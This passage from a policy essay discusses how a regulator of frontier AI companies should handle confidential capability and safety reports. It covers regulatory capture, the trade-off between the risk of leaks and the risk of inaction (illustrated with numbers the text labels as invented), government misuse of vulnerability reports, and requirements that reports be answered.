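The more serious danger is that the regulator depends on the companies for its knowledge and staff, and gradually comes to see things their way, because nearly everyone who understands frontier models has worked for a developer or may want to. The White House's framework looks more exposed to this danger than Amodei's essay does. Axios reported that officials had shared a draft with selected companies, which sent back changes, and that the White House planned to keep the text secret. Anyone can read and criticize Amodei's essay. Congress can reduce the danger by debating the rules in public and letting outside scientists comment on the thresholds, even if the reports stay confidential.

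### Leaks, misuse and unread reports

A regulator with good information would hold a list of what unreleased models can do, which safeguards are weak and which companies are in trouble. Spies and criminals would badly want that list. Sending each report to only one office would reduce the risk of a leak but increase the risk that nobody acts on the report.

Suppose each office has a 10 percent chance of leaking a given report and a 50 percent chance of failing to act on it. These numbers are also invented:

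| Offices that receive the report | Chance of a leak | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 50% |
| Two | 19% | 25% |
| Three | 27% | 13% |

The calculation again assumes independence, but three offices are not independent if each expects another to deal with the problem, so one of them has to be in charge.

How widely a report should be shared depends on what it contains. A leaked figure for computing use would put a company at some disadvantage to its rivals, but a leaked method for breaking a common cipher could do enormous damage. Officials can therefore share numbers and dates fairly widely and leave the method on the developer's own computers, where a few cleared specialists can inspect it.

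Governments can also misuse reports without leaking them. The NSA, for example, might keep a new weakness to use in its own code-breaking instead of getting it fixed. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the June order, provides for a joint effort to find software flaws, confirm them and distribute patches. A reporting law should go further and require an agency that receives a report of a weakness to start getting it fixed, unless a body outside the agency agrees to a delay.

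Political misuse is harder to prove. Anthropic warned investors that it would probably face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thought the demand for testimony appeared to confirm this. The demand came on the day the company began pitching its shares. But OpenAI received the same kind of subpoena for documents, so the evidence that Anthropic was singled out is thin. The timing does show how much an official could harm a company by choosing when to act, and an official with the company's confidential reports could choose a more damaging moment. A log of who opened each report, and why, would at least give a court or an inspector a record to examine.

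The opposite failure, leaving reports unanswered, attracts less attention because there is no scandal until something goes wrong. CDT warned that vague disclosure requirements use up regulators' limited capacity while companies comply with token statements. Secrecy makes this worse, since outsiders can't complain about a report they don't know exists. The law should name an official who must answer each report within, say, five working days, and the regulator should publish how many reports it received, opened and answered. Those counts would not help a thief, and a regulator that had answered only three of 70 reports would have to explain why.
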